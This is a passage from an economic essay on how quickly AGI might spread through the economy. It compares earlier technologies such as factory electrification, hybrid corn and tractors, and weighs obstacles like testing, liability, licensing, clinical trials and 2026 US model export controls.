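Byrnes expects new firms to undercut any firm that becomes bureaucratic as it grows, unless the older firm has a crucial patent or uses its market power to keep rivals out.

This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's case, which rests heavily on the slowness of organisations. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues used the term "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence would transform society by itself, by eliminating such bottlenecks. Patel's reply is less sweeping, because it allows old organisations to stay slow as long as customers are free to leave them.

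How long this takes depends on how quickly the new firms grow. Suppose AI-run accountancy firms start with 1 per cent of the market. If their share doubles every year, they pass half of the market in the sixth year. If it doubles every three years, they need about seventeen years, which gives the older firms plenty of time to convert. The faster case could barely show up in surveys that count firms, because two AI-run firms out of a hundred might be doing half of the industry's work by then.

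Low prices would help the new firms grow, but would not be enough. A client may be tied to its current accountant until the end of the year, and that accountant knows things about the client's business that aren't written down. Some of the work, such as auditing, requires a licence. If the AI-run firm were a chain of clinics, it would also need buildings, equipment and, until robots were good enough, human nurses. It would have to find another site to serve a thousand more customers, while a software company could do so by adding computing power.

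Anthropic developed Claude Code for its own staff, and several hundred of them were soon using it and reporting its faults. Amodei trained in biology, but says that Anthropic launched a coding product rather than a drug company because it had none of the resources a drug company needs. AGI could supply the scientists, but a drug company would still need laboratories, factories and patients willing to join its trials. Patel responds that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, so better drugs would mean less time wasted on failed trials, and he supposes that a trial might take a year. Amodei agrees that trials will become much faster, though "not infinitely fast".

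New firms would also probably appear first where people already know about AI and have money to invest in it. Amodei worries that growth could reach 50 per cent a year in Silicon Valley and places with social ties to it, while other regions grow little faster than they do now.

A new firm may find trust the hardest thing to obtain, because it has no track record. "Some Simple Economics of AGI", a paper described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, concludes that once machines can do most tasks, people's ability to control and benefit from the machine economy will depend on how much of their effort goes into monitoring and checking. Suppose a lawyer takes eight hours to draft a contract and half an hour to check one drafted by AI. A law firm whose clients insist on a human check can then produce sixteen contracts a day for each lawyer instead of one. This is more than enough to undercut its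 rivals, but a faster AI would not raise the number. If a proper check took four hours, the firm could produce only two contracts a day for each lawyer, and would need half as many lawyers as an ordinary firm to do the same work. Another AI could do the checking, but a client who didn't trust the first AI would need some reason to trust the second.

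## How long did earlier technologies take, and did profit speed them up?

The choice between converting an old firm and starting a new one also arose when electric motors began to compete with steam engines in the 1880s. Owners of existing factories mostly kept what they had, and the change to electric power took about forty years. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, described this history in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, because he thought computers might follow the same course.

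### How factories went electric

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied about half by 1920 and 80 per cent by 1930.

According to History News Network's account of David's paper, electric motors had to fit into factories built around one huge steam engine. The engine drove the whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed. Owners stacked the floors around it and placed machines where the belts could reach them, regardless of the order the work called for.

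An owner who replaced the steam engine with one big motor kept the belts, the floors and the awkward layout. He could hope to save only energy, and Wengenroth (1993) writes in *How They Won the Market* that electricity could hardly compete with established steam power on energy costs. Motors could succeed only where they did something steam could not easily do.

Electric motors let factories drive each machine separately. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work and spread out over a single floor, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the others. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930. He concludes that it saved energy, but that it mattered more because factories got more output from the same labour and equipment.

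To get the full benefit of electricity, an owner needed a new factory, and the old one usually still worked. Suppose a steam factory costs $100,000 a year to run. An electric factory with the same output costs $70,000 a year to run, plus $50,000 a year for the new building, for a total of $120,000. The owner of the steam factory saves money by keeping it until it wears out. Someone who has to build a factory anyway would choose electricity, but could not undercut the steam factory, whose owner has already paid for the building. David noted that fast-growing industries could electrify sooner because they were already building new plants.

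The gains appeared late in the national figures. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) find that American manufacturing productivity began to grow markedly faster after the First World War, and they attribute this to the new kind of factory. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown exceptionally fast in the 1910s.

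*Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, and finds that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. National figures cannot show this because they combine both groups. Factories near hydropower plants were more likely to electrify, and the study links the delays to the slow development of power lines and of finance. Some owners therefore had to wait until electricity was available and they could afford it, however willing they were to reorganise their factories.

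### Why productivity can fall first

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most industries use and that prompts further inventions in each. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that such technologies make official productivity figures misleading, because firms must invest in things statisticians hardly measure, such as new procedures and staff training.

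Suppose a firm of 100 people produces $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the business around a new technology, and output falls to $9 million a year. The firm looks 10 per cent less productive, although it is building something valuable. In the third year the ten return to their usual work, and the redesigned firm produces $12 million. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the gain because the figures leave out the two years of redesign that made it possible. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like the letter J.

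Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied their model to American spending on research, software and computer hardware. They estimated that true productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. Firms were evidently still making these hidden investments, especially in software, decades after computers had reached most offices. The effect of AI was small but growing.

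If AGI followed this pattern, productivity statistics could look poor for several years even while firms were adopting it quickly. But a firm whose redesign is failing also produces less, so a dip alone doesn't show that a rise will follow.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

Electricity was not unusually slow to spread. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. Countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, with a median of 35 years. The version published in 2010 gives an average of 45 years.

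Records of when a country first used a technology are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the later growth in its use. In their model, use grows steeply at first and then more gently, so a country where growth is slowing more sharply than in another at the same time probably started later. For steam and motor ships, this method estimates that use began in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. It gave usable estimates for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data.

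*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. It also found that, over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but fell further behind in how heavily they used them. On average, countries outside the West used a technology about half as intensively as Western countries.

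Comin and his colleagues measure the lag until a country starts using a technology, whereas the adoption lag defined earlier ends when the technology is in wide use. They also count poor countries equally with rich ones, which raises the average. The 45-year figure is therefore the wrong number to use for how long AGI would take to spread through the American economy.

Comin and Hobijn found that for every ten years later a technology was invented, countries adopted it an average of 4.3 years sooner after its invention. The trend was about the same before and after 1950, so computers did not cause it. It cannot continue indefinitely, since lags would eventually fall below zero. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo have since added mobile networks and green energy in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, bringing the total to 31 technologies. The table gives average lags for some of these technologies.

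| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag before a country adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

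Solar power and electric cars are exceptions to the trend, largely because of the start dates chosen. Fink and his co-authors date solar power from a cell made at Bell Labs in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973. Nobody in 1954 could have run a town cheaply on solar cells, so most of the 56 years went on making them better and cheaper. The short lag for 4G is measured differently, by the number of people a network covers, whether or not they use it.

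*Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, collects other researchers' measurements of how long technologies took to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual users. A study of 265 innovations found that most took 15 to 30 years. Steam locomotives took 54 years, diesel locomotives 25, and hybrid corn 4 to 12.

### Hybrid corn and the value of switching

Hybrid corn is seed that breeders produce by crossing selected lines. It spread across the United States from the 1930s, much faster in some places than in others, and the economist Zvi Griliches wanted to know why. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic, to the share of land under hybrid seed in each state and district:

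share = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time in years, K is the ceiling that the share approaches, a sets when adoption gets going, and b sets its speed. Adoption takes about 4.4 ÷ b years to go from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths, so the range of 4 to 12 years corresponds to values of b from about 1.1 down to 0.37.

Griliches explained all three numbers largely by profit. Seed companies first developed varieties for areas where they could sell a lot of seed at low cost. Where hybrids added more to the value of the crop, farmers switched faster once suitable seed was on sale, and more of them eventually switched.

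The factory figures of 5 per cent in 1899, 50 per cent in 1920 and 80 per cent in 1930 fit a logistic curve with b of about 0.14, which means the share took roughly 31 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Even the slowest corn districts took less than half as long. A farmer could try hybrid seed in one field with an existing plough and barn and compare the harvests in the autumn, while a manufacturer had to commit to a building.

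Richard Sutch challenges Griliches's account in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*. He argues that the droughts of 1934 and especially 1936 led most farmers to follow the first adopters, and that adoption then sped up because breeders introduced varieties with better yields. Profit is still part of this explanation, but it varied from year to year with the weather and the quality of the seed. Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a curve that depended only on time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model in which adoption depended directly on profitability.

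### Machines that cost more than seed

Edwin Mansfield asked the same question about industrial equipment, which usually requires a much larger outlay. His *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961) examined how quickly twelve innovations spread among large firms in coal, steel, brewing and railways. He measured profitability by comparing how soon an innovation paid for itself with how soon firms normally required an investment to do so, and he measured the outlay relative to the size of the firm.

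In Mansfield's model, a firm is more likely to adopt a technique when more of its rivals have done so, because their experience makes the decision less risky. Each year, the chance that a remaining firm adopts it is b times the share of firms that already have. If b is 0.5, 5% of the remaining firms adopt the technique in a year when 10% of the industry already has it, and 25% do when half the industry has it. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve, taking about nine years to rise from 10% to 90% of firms. Mansfield found that b was higher for more profitable innovations and lower for those that required a larger investment.

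Twelve innovations is a small sample, and because all of them eventually succeeded, we can learn little from the result about machines that looked profitable and failed. But the result fits the two market-research companies described earlier. Based on Mansfield's pattern, we would expect AI to spread quickly if all such companies could recover $10 million in nine months, and slowly if they had to spend $60 million and wait eleven years, even though both groups would eventually make money from the same AI.

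His model also implies that adoption starts slowly even when the profit is large, because there are few adopters to imitate. Free trials or a test result that everyone trusts could shorten this early phase.

### The tractor that was not good enough

Between 1910 and 1960, tractors replaced most of the horses and mules on American farms, whose numbers fell from more than 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Tractors were about as cheap in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, when farmers bought far more of them. Many historians therefore concluded that farmers had been slow to see their own interest, or that something was holding them back. One study of the Midwestern corn belt estimated that for every farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but had not.

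Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers face no barriers to adopting tractors. They can rent any machine, land or animal, and each year they choose the cheapest combination. From actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model calculates how many tractors they would have used. The result is close to the real number throughout the fifty years.

It gives two reasons for the slow start. The first is that early tractors were much worse than later ones. The quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, according to an estimate based on the prices buyers paid for particular features, so a 1920 model at the same price was a much worse bargain. When Manuelli and Seshadri held quality at its 1910 level, their model predicted far fewer tractors than farmers actually had, especially after 1940.

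The second reason is that horses needed more labour than tractors, so they were cheap to keep while farm wages were low. Wages hardly changed from 1910 to 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. The model gives about 30 per cent fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages are fixed at their 1910 level.

The close fit is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's settings to match the real figures for 1910 and 1960, and adjusted farm productivity to reproduce actual output in every year. The model also takes the improvement of tractors as given. If manufacturers were slow to improve them because of, say, patents or a lack of finance, the model would not explain that delay. Still, the result shows that a lag of decades is possible even if farmers don't resist change and institutions don't obstruct it.

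Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, adds that early tractors did only a few jobs. They spread quickly among farmers who needed those jobs done, but adoption across all farms in the 1920s was slow because tractors reached other crops only after manufacturers had developed a general-purpose machine.

If a technology spread slowly because its early versions were poor, its history is a bad guide to how quickly people would adopt a good version. Factories probably took forty years to electrify partly because motors and power supplies were still improving, and partly because owners kept old buildings that they would not have chosen to build again.

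### Generative AI, the PC and the internet

Generative AI has had a faster start than the personal computer or the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports the August 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, in which about 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. ChatGPT had then been out for less than two years. The comparable figures were 20 per cent for the internet after two years and 20 per cent for the personal computer after three, the earliest point for which there are data (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

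Generative AI's lead over the PC is smaller at work. The first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that workers had taken up generative AI as fast as the PC, but the journal version, with data from late 2024, finds that they took it up faster. By then 45 per cent of the age group studied used it, and 27 per cent of those with jobs had used it for work in the previous week, but only 10 per cent did so every working day.

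Use of generative AI has kept rising since. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that the share of people who use it at work or at home reached 62 per cent in May 2026. Only a quarter of users used it every day, which is about 15 per cent of everyone surveyed. One survey of use at work shows a fall, while two others show a continued rise towards half of all workers.

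The comparison favours AI partly because it costs so little to try. An early PC was expensive and its owner had to learn to operate it, and PCs took twenty years to reach most American homes after the first mass-market model launched in 1981. Chatbots run on computers, phones and internet connections that took decades to spread but that people already have. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, attribute AI's fast uptake to this existing digital infrastructure and to users needing only to type or speak. They work for Anthropic, which sells such a chatbot, but neither point is controversial.

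The survey figures are good evidence that people would try AGI quickly, but weak evidence about the slower stage of adaptation, which once required manufacturers to rebuild their factories.

### Is AGI another technology of this kind?

The case for treating AGI like electricity is that the changes firms had to make slowed adoption more than any lack of demand did. Factory owners wanted higher profits in 1900 as much as firms do now, but they still needed about thirty years because the motor was only one part of what they had to change. Appel and colleagues see signs of a similar obstacle in how businesses use Anthropic's models. Complex tasks need a lot of background information, and some firms may have to modernise their data at great cost before a model can access it. Each earlier technology was also new in some way that might have seemed to make past delays irrelevant, yet the lags shortened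 only gradually.

The argument against expecting similar lags for AGI is that two of their main causes would be absent. First, tractors and solar cells were poor products for decades, but AGI could, by definition, do the work as soon as it arrived. It could still be too expensive at first, as solar cells were, and the lag would then depend on how fast its cost fell. Second, a manufacturer in 1900 had to find one of the few engineers who knew how to lay out an electric factory, whereas AGI could plan its own introduction, as Byrnes and Patel expect.

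Old buildings are a stronger reason to expect delay, though how much depends on the industry. In the earlier example, the old factory survived because it cost $100,000 a year to run, while the new electric one cost $120,000 a year in all. The market-research company that keeps its analysts spends $18 million a year, and its rival with AI spends $4.5 million. Even if the rival also had to pay $5 million a year to the investors who set it up, its costs would be little more than half as high. The older company could not delay switching until its existing equipment wore out. In steelmaking, where wages are a smaller share of costs and a newcomer would need to build a mill, the old plant could keep running for many years.

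Hybrid corn is therefore a better precedent than electricity for office work that a firm can hand over piece by piece. A manager can give AGI one task and compare the results, as a farmer did with one field. A reasonable first guess is that AGI's share of such work will take 4 to 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Where AGI pays off only after a firm has rebuilt its premises or bought robots, the electric motor's thirty years are more relevant, though better planning might shorten that time.

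Differences in wages could make either comparison misleading. Farmers replaced their horses fastest in the 1940s, when wages were rising for reasons that had little to do with tractors, whereas AGI might itself lower wages.

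## Which laws, institutions and habits would slow adoption?

Farmers in the 1930s could plant hybrid corn without anyone's permission, but a hospital that wanted to use AGI to diagnose patients would first have to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles like these to keep AI's effects gradual for decades, however good the technology becomes.

A guide on the blog AI as Normal Technology argues that many limits on the power of AI "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI could not escape them by improving its own design, just as a better engine doesn't raise the speed limit. This would apply even to an AGI that everyone wanted to use. The argument is much less true of some obstacles than of others.

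### Testing AI where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Epic Systems, whose medical-records software more than half of American hospitals use, makes the tool. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and other care providers had introduced it since 2017. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, did not have to review it first, and nobody monitored how well it worked across hospitals.

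Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the tool against the records of 38,455 patients at their own hospital. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the tool raised an alert for 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and missed the other two thirds. It also raised 6,128 false alarms, 88 per cent of all its alerts. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers found the tool to be 63 per cent accurate, while Epic had claimed 76 to 83 per cent. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the tool rated the patient with sepsis as the higher risk 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

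Later research suggests that even the 63 per cent figure overstated the tool's performance. Some of the tool's data came from tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis. Using only data from before doctors suspected sepsis, the tool did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The tool also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases and more cancer patients (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*), so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that it will work well at another.

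The example gives hospitals a good reason to test AI slowly, but it doesn't suggest that they do, because the tool reached many hospitals before anyone outside Epic had published a credible test of it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they have seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even without regulation, but this tool looks like an exception.

AGI would make far fewer mistakes, but users would still have to find out how many it makes. Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, and an AI would save it $20 on each, or $2 million a year. A serious mistake costs $500,000, and the insurer's staff almost never make one. The AI is worth using only if it makes fewer than four such mistakes a year, or one in 25,000 claims. As a rule of thumb, the insurer can be 95 per cent sure of this only after the AI has handled 75,000 claims (three times 25,000) without a serious mistake,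 which takes nine months. If a mistake costs $5 million, the AI has to be ten times as safe, and the test takes seven and a half years.

Even a perfect AI would need a test that long, because the length depends on the saving and the cost of a mistake. The insurer could save time by running the AI on old claims or pooling results with other insurers, but old records can mislead, as they did with sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely make each round of road testing much larger than the last.

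### Who pays for a mistake

The insurer in this example waits because mistakes are expensive, not because a law forces it to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control of AI, since badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that caution caused Waymo's success in self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and now leads the industry on safety. Its rival Cruise moved faster, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, and its owner decided to close it. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right, but three companies are a very small sample, and in Cruise's case a regulator imposed much of the penalty.

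They accept that business incentives don't always favour caution. American meatpackers, mines and steamboat companies neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Social media companies have arguably done the same, partly because it is hard to show that a particular product caused a particular harm. A crash is easy to trace to a car, but if AGI gave millions of people slightly bad financial advice, few would find out, and the company selling the system would have little reason to delay its release.

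Liability can also delay adoption where nobody is sure who would have to pay. The American Council on Science and Health's *A.I. Systems Diagnosing Sepsis* argues that if Epic's tool misses a case of sepsis, responsibility rests with the user, because Epic offers only "clinical support". A hospital therefore risks a lawsuit over software whose accuracy it may not know. AGI could shorten this delay, because a developer confident in its system could offer to pay for the system's mistakes. But insurers would still have no past claims to base premiums on, and courts might take years to decide the first cases.

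### Licences, budgets and new routines

An AGI could pass every medical and legal exam and still break the law by practising, because licensing laws reserve the work for people. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI as an example. Greater skill would not remove this barrier, and it might make members of the profession defend the rule harder, since they would lose more without it.

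But a licensed person can sign for work that AI has done, like the lawyer in the earlier example who only checked the contracts AI wrote. In such cases, licensing limits the gain from AI without preventing its adoption.

Public bodies face a further delay when they buy anything large. Suppose a city wants AI to process building permits. Officials spend three months writing the specification, wait nine months for the next annual budget, and then need six months to invite bids and hear objections from losing bidders. AGI could write the specification overnight, which would cut the total from eighteen months to fifteen, but the city would still have to wait for the budget and give people time to bid and object. Large firms also buy slowly, as Amodei found when selling coding tools, but a chief executive can speed up a purchase more easily than a city official can.

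After buying an AI system, an organisation still has to reorganise its work around it. In *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, Yasir Tarabichi, a doctor at the MetroHealth hospital system in Ohio, describes a sepsis warning system that helped patients. He credits the staff's work on where and how a warning could improve their response, and calls the model "merely the tool that brought the team together". AGI could propose such a plan in minutes, and perhaps a better one, but the doctors and nurses would still have to agree to it and practise it.

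Hospitals adopt AI much faster when it fits what they already do. *The deployment has already happened*, a newsletter article from 2026, reports that Kaiser Permanente has introduced AI across forty hospitals to write up doctors' conversations with patients, and that Banner Health gave 55,000 employees a chatbot. A doctor who reads and corrects the notes keeps the same duties and legal responsibility, whereas an AI that decided on the treatment would change both. Adoption speed can therefore differ more between two tasks in one hospital than between medicine and another industry.

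### Workers and voters

Workers can delay adoption by contract. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck in October 2024, partly over automation, and won a six-year contract that rules out fully automated equipment. Employers cannot use such equipment during those six years, even if the technology improves, unless the union agrees to change the contract.

Employers may be able to buy such agreement if the gains are large enough. Suppose the market-research company with the easy task gave each of the 100 analysts it replaced a year's pay. Its one-off cost would rise from $10 million to $25 million, and it would recover the money in 22 months instead of nine, which is still an attractive investment. Workers without a union can also delay adoption, because much of the knowledge a firm depends on exists only in their heads, and they have little reason to explain their jobs to the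 AI that will replace them.

Opposition from the wider public is harder to buy off, because there are too many opponents and they want different things. Kapoor and colleagues note that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that growing distrust of AI in the United States increasingly takes the form of anger at data centres. AGI might reduce some of this opposition by bringing cheaper goods and better medicine. But it would also threaten many more jobs than today's AI does, and voters might notice the lost jobs before the benefits.

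### From a new drug to a cured patient

Amodei thinks that AGI could in theory invent a cure for every disease. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he asks how long it would then take to cure everyone, since someone also has to manufacture each drug, get it approved by the regulator and deliver it. Approval requires clinical trials in volunteers to test whether the drug is safe and works. The table shows how far AGI might shorten each step.

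| Step | What takes the time | What AGI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finding a promising drug and testing it in the laboratory | Most of the thinking, but not the time that cells and animals take to respond |
| Clinical trials | Finding volunteers, then waiting to see what happens to them | Planning and recruitment, but little of the waiting |
| Approval | Preparing the evidence, then reviewing it | Nearly all the paperwork, if the regulator accepts AI's help |
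| Manufacture | Building and inspecting factories | Design and planning, and construction once robots are good enough |
| Delivery | Staffing clinics, reaching remote places, persuading patients | Planning and some of the persuasion, but little of the physical work without robots |

Amodei's first comparison is with the COVID-19 vaccines, which he says took a year and a half to reach everyone. Inventing the vaccines faster would have saved very little of that time. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and most of the rest of the year went on trials. Pfizer's main trial had about 44,000 volunteers and reached its final result after 170 of them had caught COVID, 162 of whom had not received the vaccine. AGI could not have sped up those infections. The FDA then took three weeks to authorise the vaccine. Delivery was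 slower than Amodei suggests, since about a third of the world's population had still not had a dose in mid-2022.

Before the pandemic, vaccines usually took about ten years to develop. Governments shortened this by paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators let companies overlap stages of testing that normally run in sequence. The pandemic is evidence for slow adoption because trials and delivery took nearly all the time, but also for fast adoption because institutions moved several times faster than usual once enough people wanted them to.

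Amodei also compares the spread of AI to the campaign against polio. A vaccine has existed since 1955, but health workers are still trying to reach the last places where the virus spreads. He calls this the most difficult case and expects adoption to be easier in most of the economy.

AGI could also shorten trials by designing better drugs. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But if a side effect takes two years to appear, a trial has to last at least two years to find it.

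Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan used the same example when they restated their position in November 2026. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between AI and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but neglect the obstacles. People at the opposite extreme treat today's professions and rules as fixed, and would answer a promise of rapid cures by saying that trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but think the discussion should go on to ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing and how regulators could work differently. They take both AI and the obstacles seriously, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study what institutions should change.

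Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside AI to slow its adoption for decades, so their forecast depends on those obstacles remaining. If reformers halved the length of clinical trials, for example, the original forecast for medicine might be too slow, partly because people had followed Narayanan and Kapoor's advice.

### Would large gains change the rules?

Erdil and Besiroglu expect pressure to loosen restrictions on AGI, because the more it could add to output, the more firms and governments would gain by repealing the restrictions or getting round them. They compare AI with nuclear technology, where regulation has held back nuclear power in many countries but arms control has only slowed the spread of weapons. They expect limits on AI to work more like arms control, because AI offers a military advantage and much larger gains than nuclear power does.

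Erdil and Besiroglu's comparison suits the development of AI better than its everyday use, because a hospital cannot treat the public in secret the way a government can build a bomb. They also argue that restrictions will become harder to enforce as AI becomes cheaper to train. That may be true of a ban on powerful models, but cheaper training will not make it harder for an inspector to check whether a clinic has a doctor.

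In ride-hailing, the gains from a new service did lead regulators to change the rules. Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 without a taxi licence, and regulators soon ordered it to stop. It kept going, passengers liked it, and by 2013 California had created a new legal category for such companies. Uber needed little more than an app and some drivers to start, so it had many customers before regulators decided what to do.

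Housing rules, by contrast, stayed strict for decades, even though loosening them would be worth a great deal of money. In cities such as San Francisco and London, a new flat sells for far more than it costs to build, yet California has made large changes to its planning rules only in the past few years. Existing homeowners vote in the city and often benefit from high prices, while many of the people who would move into new flats vote elsewhere. Builders also could not establish themselves before the authorities acted, as Uber did, because the authorities would notice a block of flats before it was finished.

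Countries do not always copy a neighbour's successful technology. France built dozens of nuclear reactors from the 1970s and has long got most of its electricity from them, but Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there was never an international race to build nuclear power stations, because people near a station bear most of the risk of an accident. They expect no race over AI outside the military either. A country that lets unsafe AI into its hospitals mainly harms its own patients, so its rivals have no need to follow.

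These cases suggest that rules hold best when the activity is easy to see and the people who would gain from it have little say over the rules. Hospitals, courts and power stations are more like housing, while much office work is more like ride-hailing. A market-research firm run by AI, for example, needs no building permit, and its customers can be anywhere.

The gains from AGI could also be much larger than those in any of these cases. If one country's economy grew by 20 per cent a year and its neighbour's by 2 per cent, the ratio of the first economy to the second would increase about fivefold in ten years. Germany gave up far less than that when it closed its reactors. It is hard to believe that most governments would keep their rules unchanged while a rival grew that much faster. But some country would have to loosen its rules first, and the others would need to see several years of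 results before the difference was obvious. Competition between countries could therefore shorten a delay of fifty years and still leave one of, say, fifteen.

### When gradual adoption is the better choice

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) that a society can be better off adopting a powerful technology gradually. In their model, the technology raises productivity but might also cause a disaster. People learn over time how likely a disaster is, and some industries may be unable to stop using the technology once they depend on it.

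A simplified example shows why slower adoption can be better. Suppose an AI would add $100 billion a year if every firm used it, but has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would emerge after a year and cost $2 trillion if every firm depended on the AI by then. Adopting it everywhere at once carries an expected loss of $200 billion. If only a tenth of firms adopt it in the first year, society gives up $90 billion of output, but the expected loss falls to $20 billion, so the slower choice is $90 billion better on average.

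In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the first year passes without a disaster, the AI is probably safer than people feared, and more firms should adopt it. In the same model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly when the possible damage grows in proportion to the benefits. Waiting gives up only today's gain, while an irreversible mistake does more harm as the technology becomes more powerful.

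Acemoglu and Lensman's result concerns how quickly a society should adopt a technology. They expect firms to move faster than that unless regulation restrains them, because each firm counts all of its own savings but only part of the damage it might do to others. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident that business incentives will produce caution. The two views are compatible where a firm pays for its own mistakes, as a self-driving car company usually does. Where the losses fall on other people, Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives a reason to expect fast adoption followed by demands for regulation.

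### Restrictions on the models themselves

A government can also keep an AI off the market. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a framework for developers to give the government access to new models before release. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), access would last up to thirty days, and a group led by the National Security Agency was to work out the details. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

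On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got permission for a broad launch about twelve days later.

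The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name. The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, its scope was still unclear, as Conner explained in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

Delays of twelve and eighteen days hardly matter to a process that takes years, but the uncertainty they create could slow adoption. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the government for acting after release and without any agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. If the market-research company had already replaced its analysts with Fable 5, it would have had nobody to do their work for more than two weeks. To guard against this, it might keep some of the analysts or pay for a second AI, either of which would reduce its saving. A government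 that withdrew a model over security fears might also withhold AGI for much longer, and firms could not begin to adopt it until it was released.

Foreign suppliers limit how long such a restriction could last. The framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Some of the most advanced open models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, are Chinese. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. This supports Erdil and Besiroglu's view that governments will struggle to keep powerful AI from spreading. A company that lost access to Fable 5 could switch to a Chinese model within days if that model was good enough. A hospital that switched would still need a doctor's signature.

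## Would other scarce inputs limit the return on AGI?

Even if every government let AGI do any job, its owners might earn far less than the wages it replaced. A bakery with one oven can sell only a few more loaves however much dough it has, so it won't pay much for extra dough. Human-level work could become cheap in the same way if the economy ran short of something else.

### Why plentiful work becomes cheap

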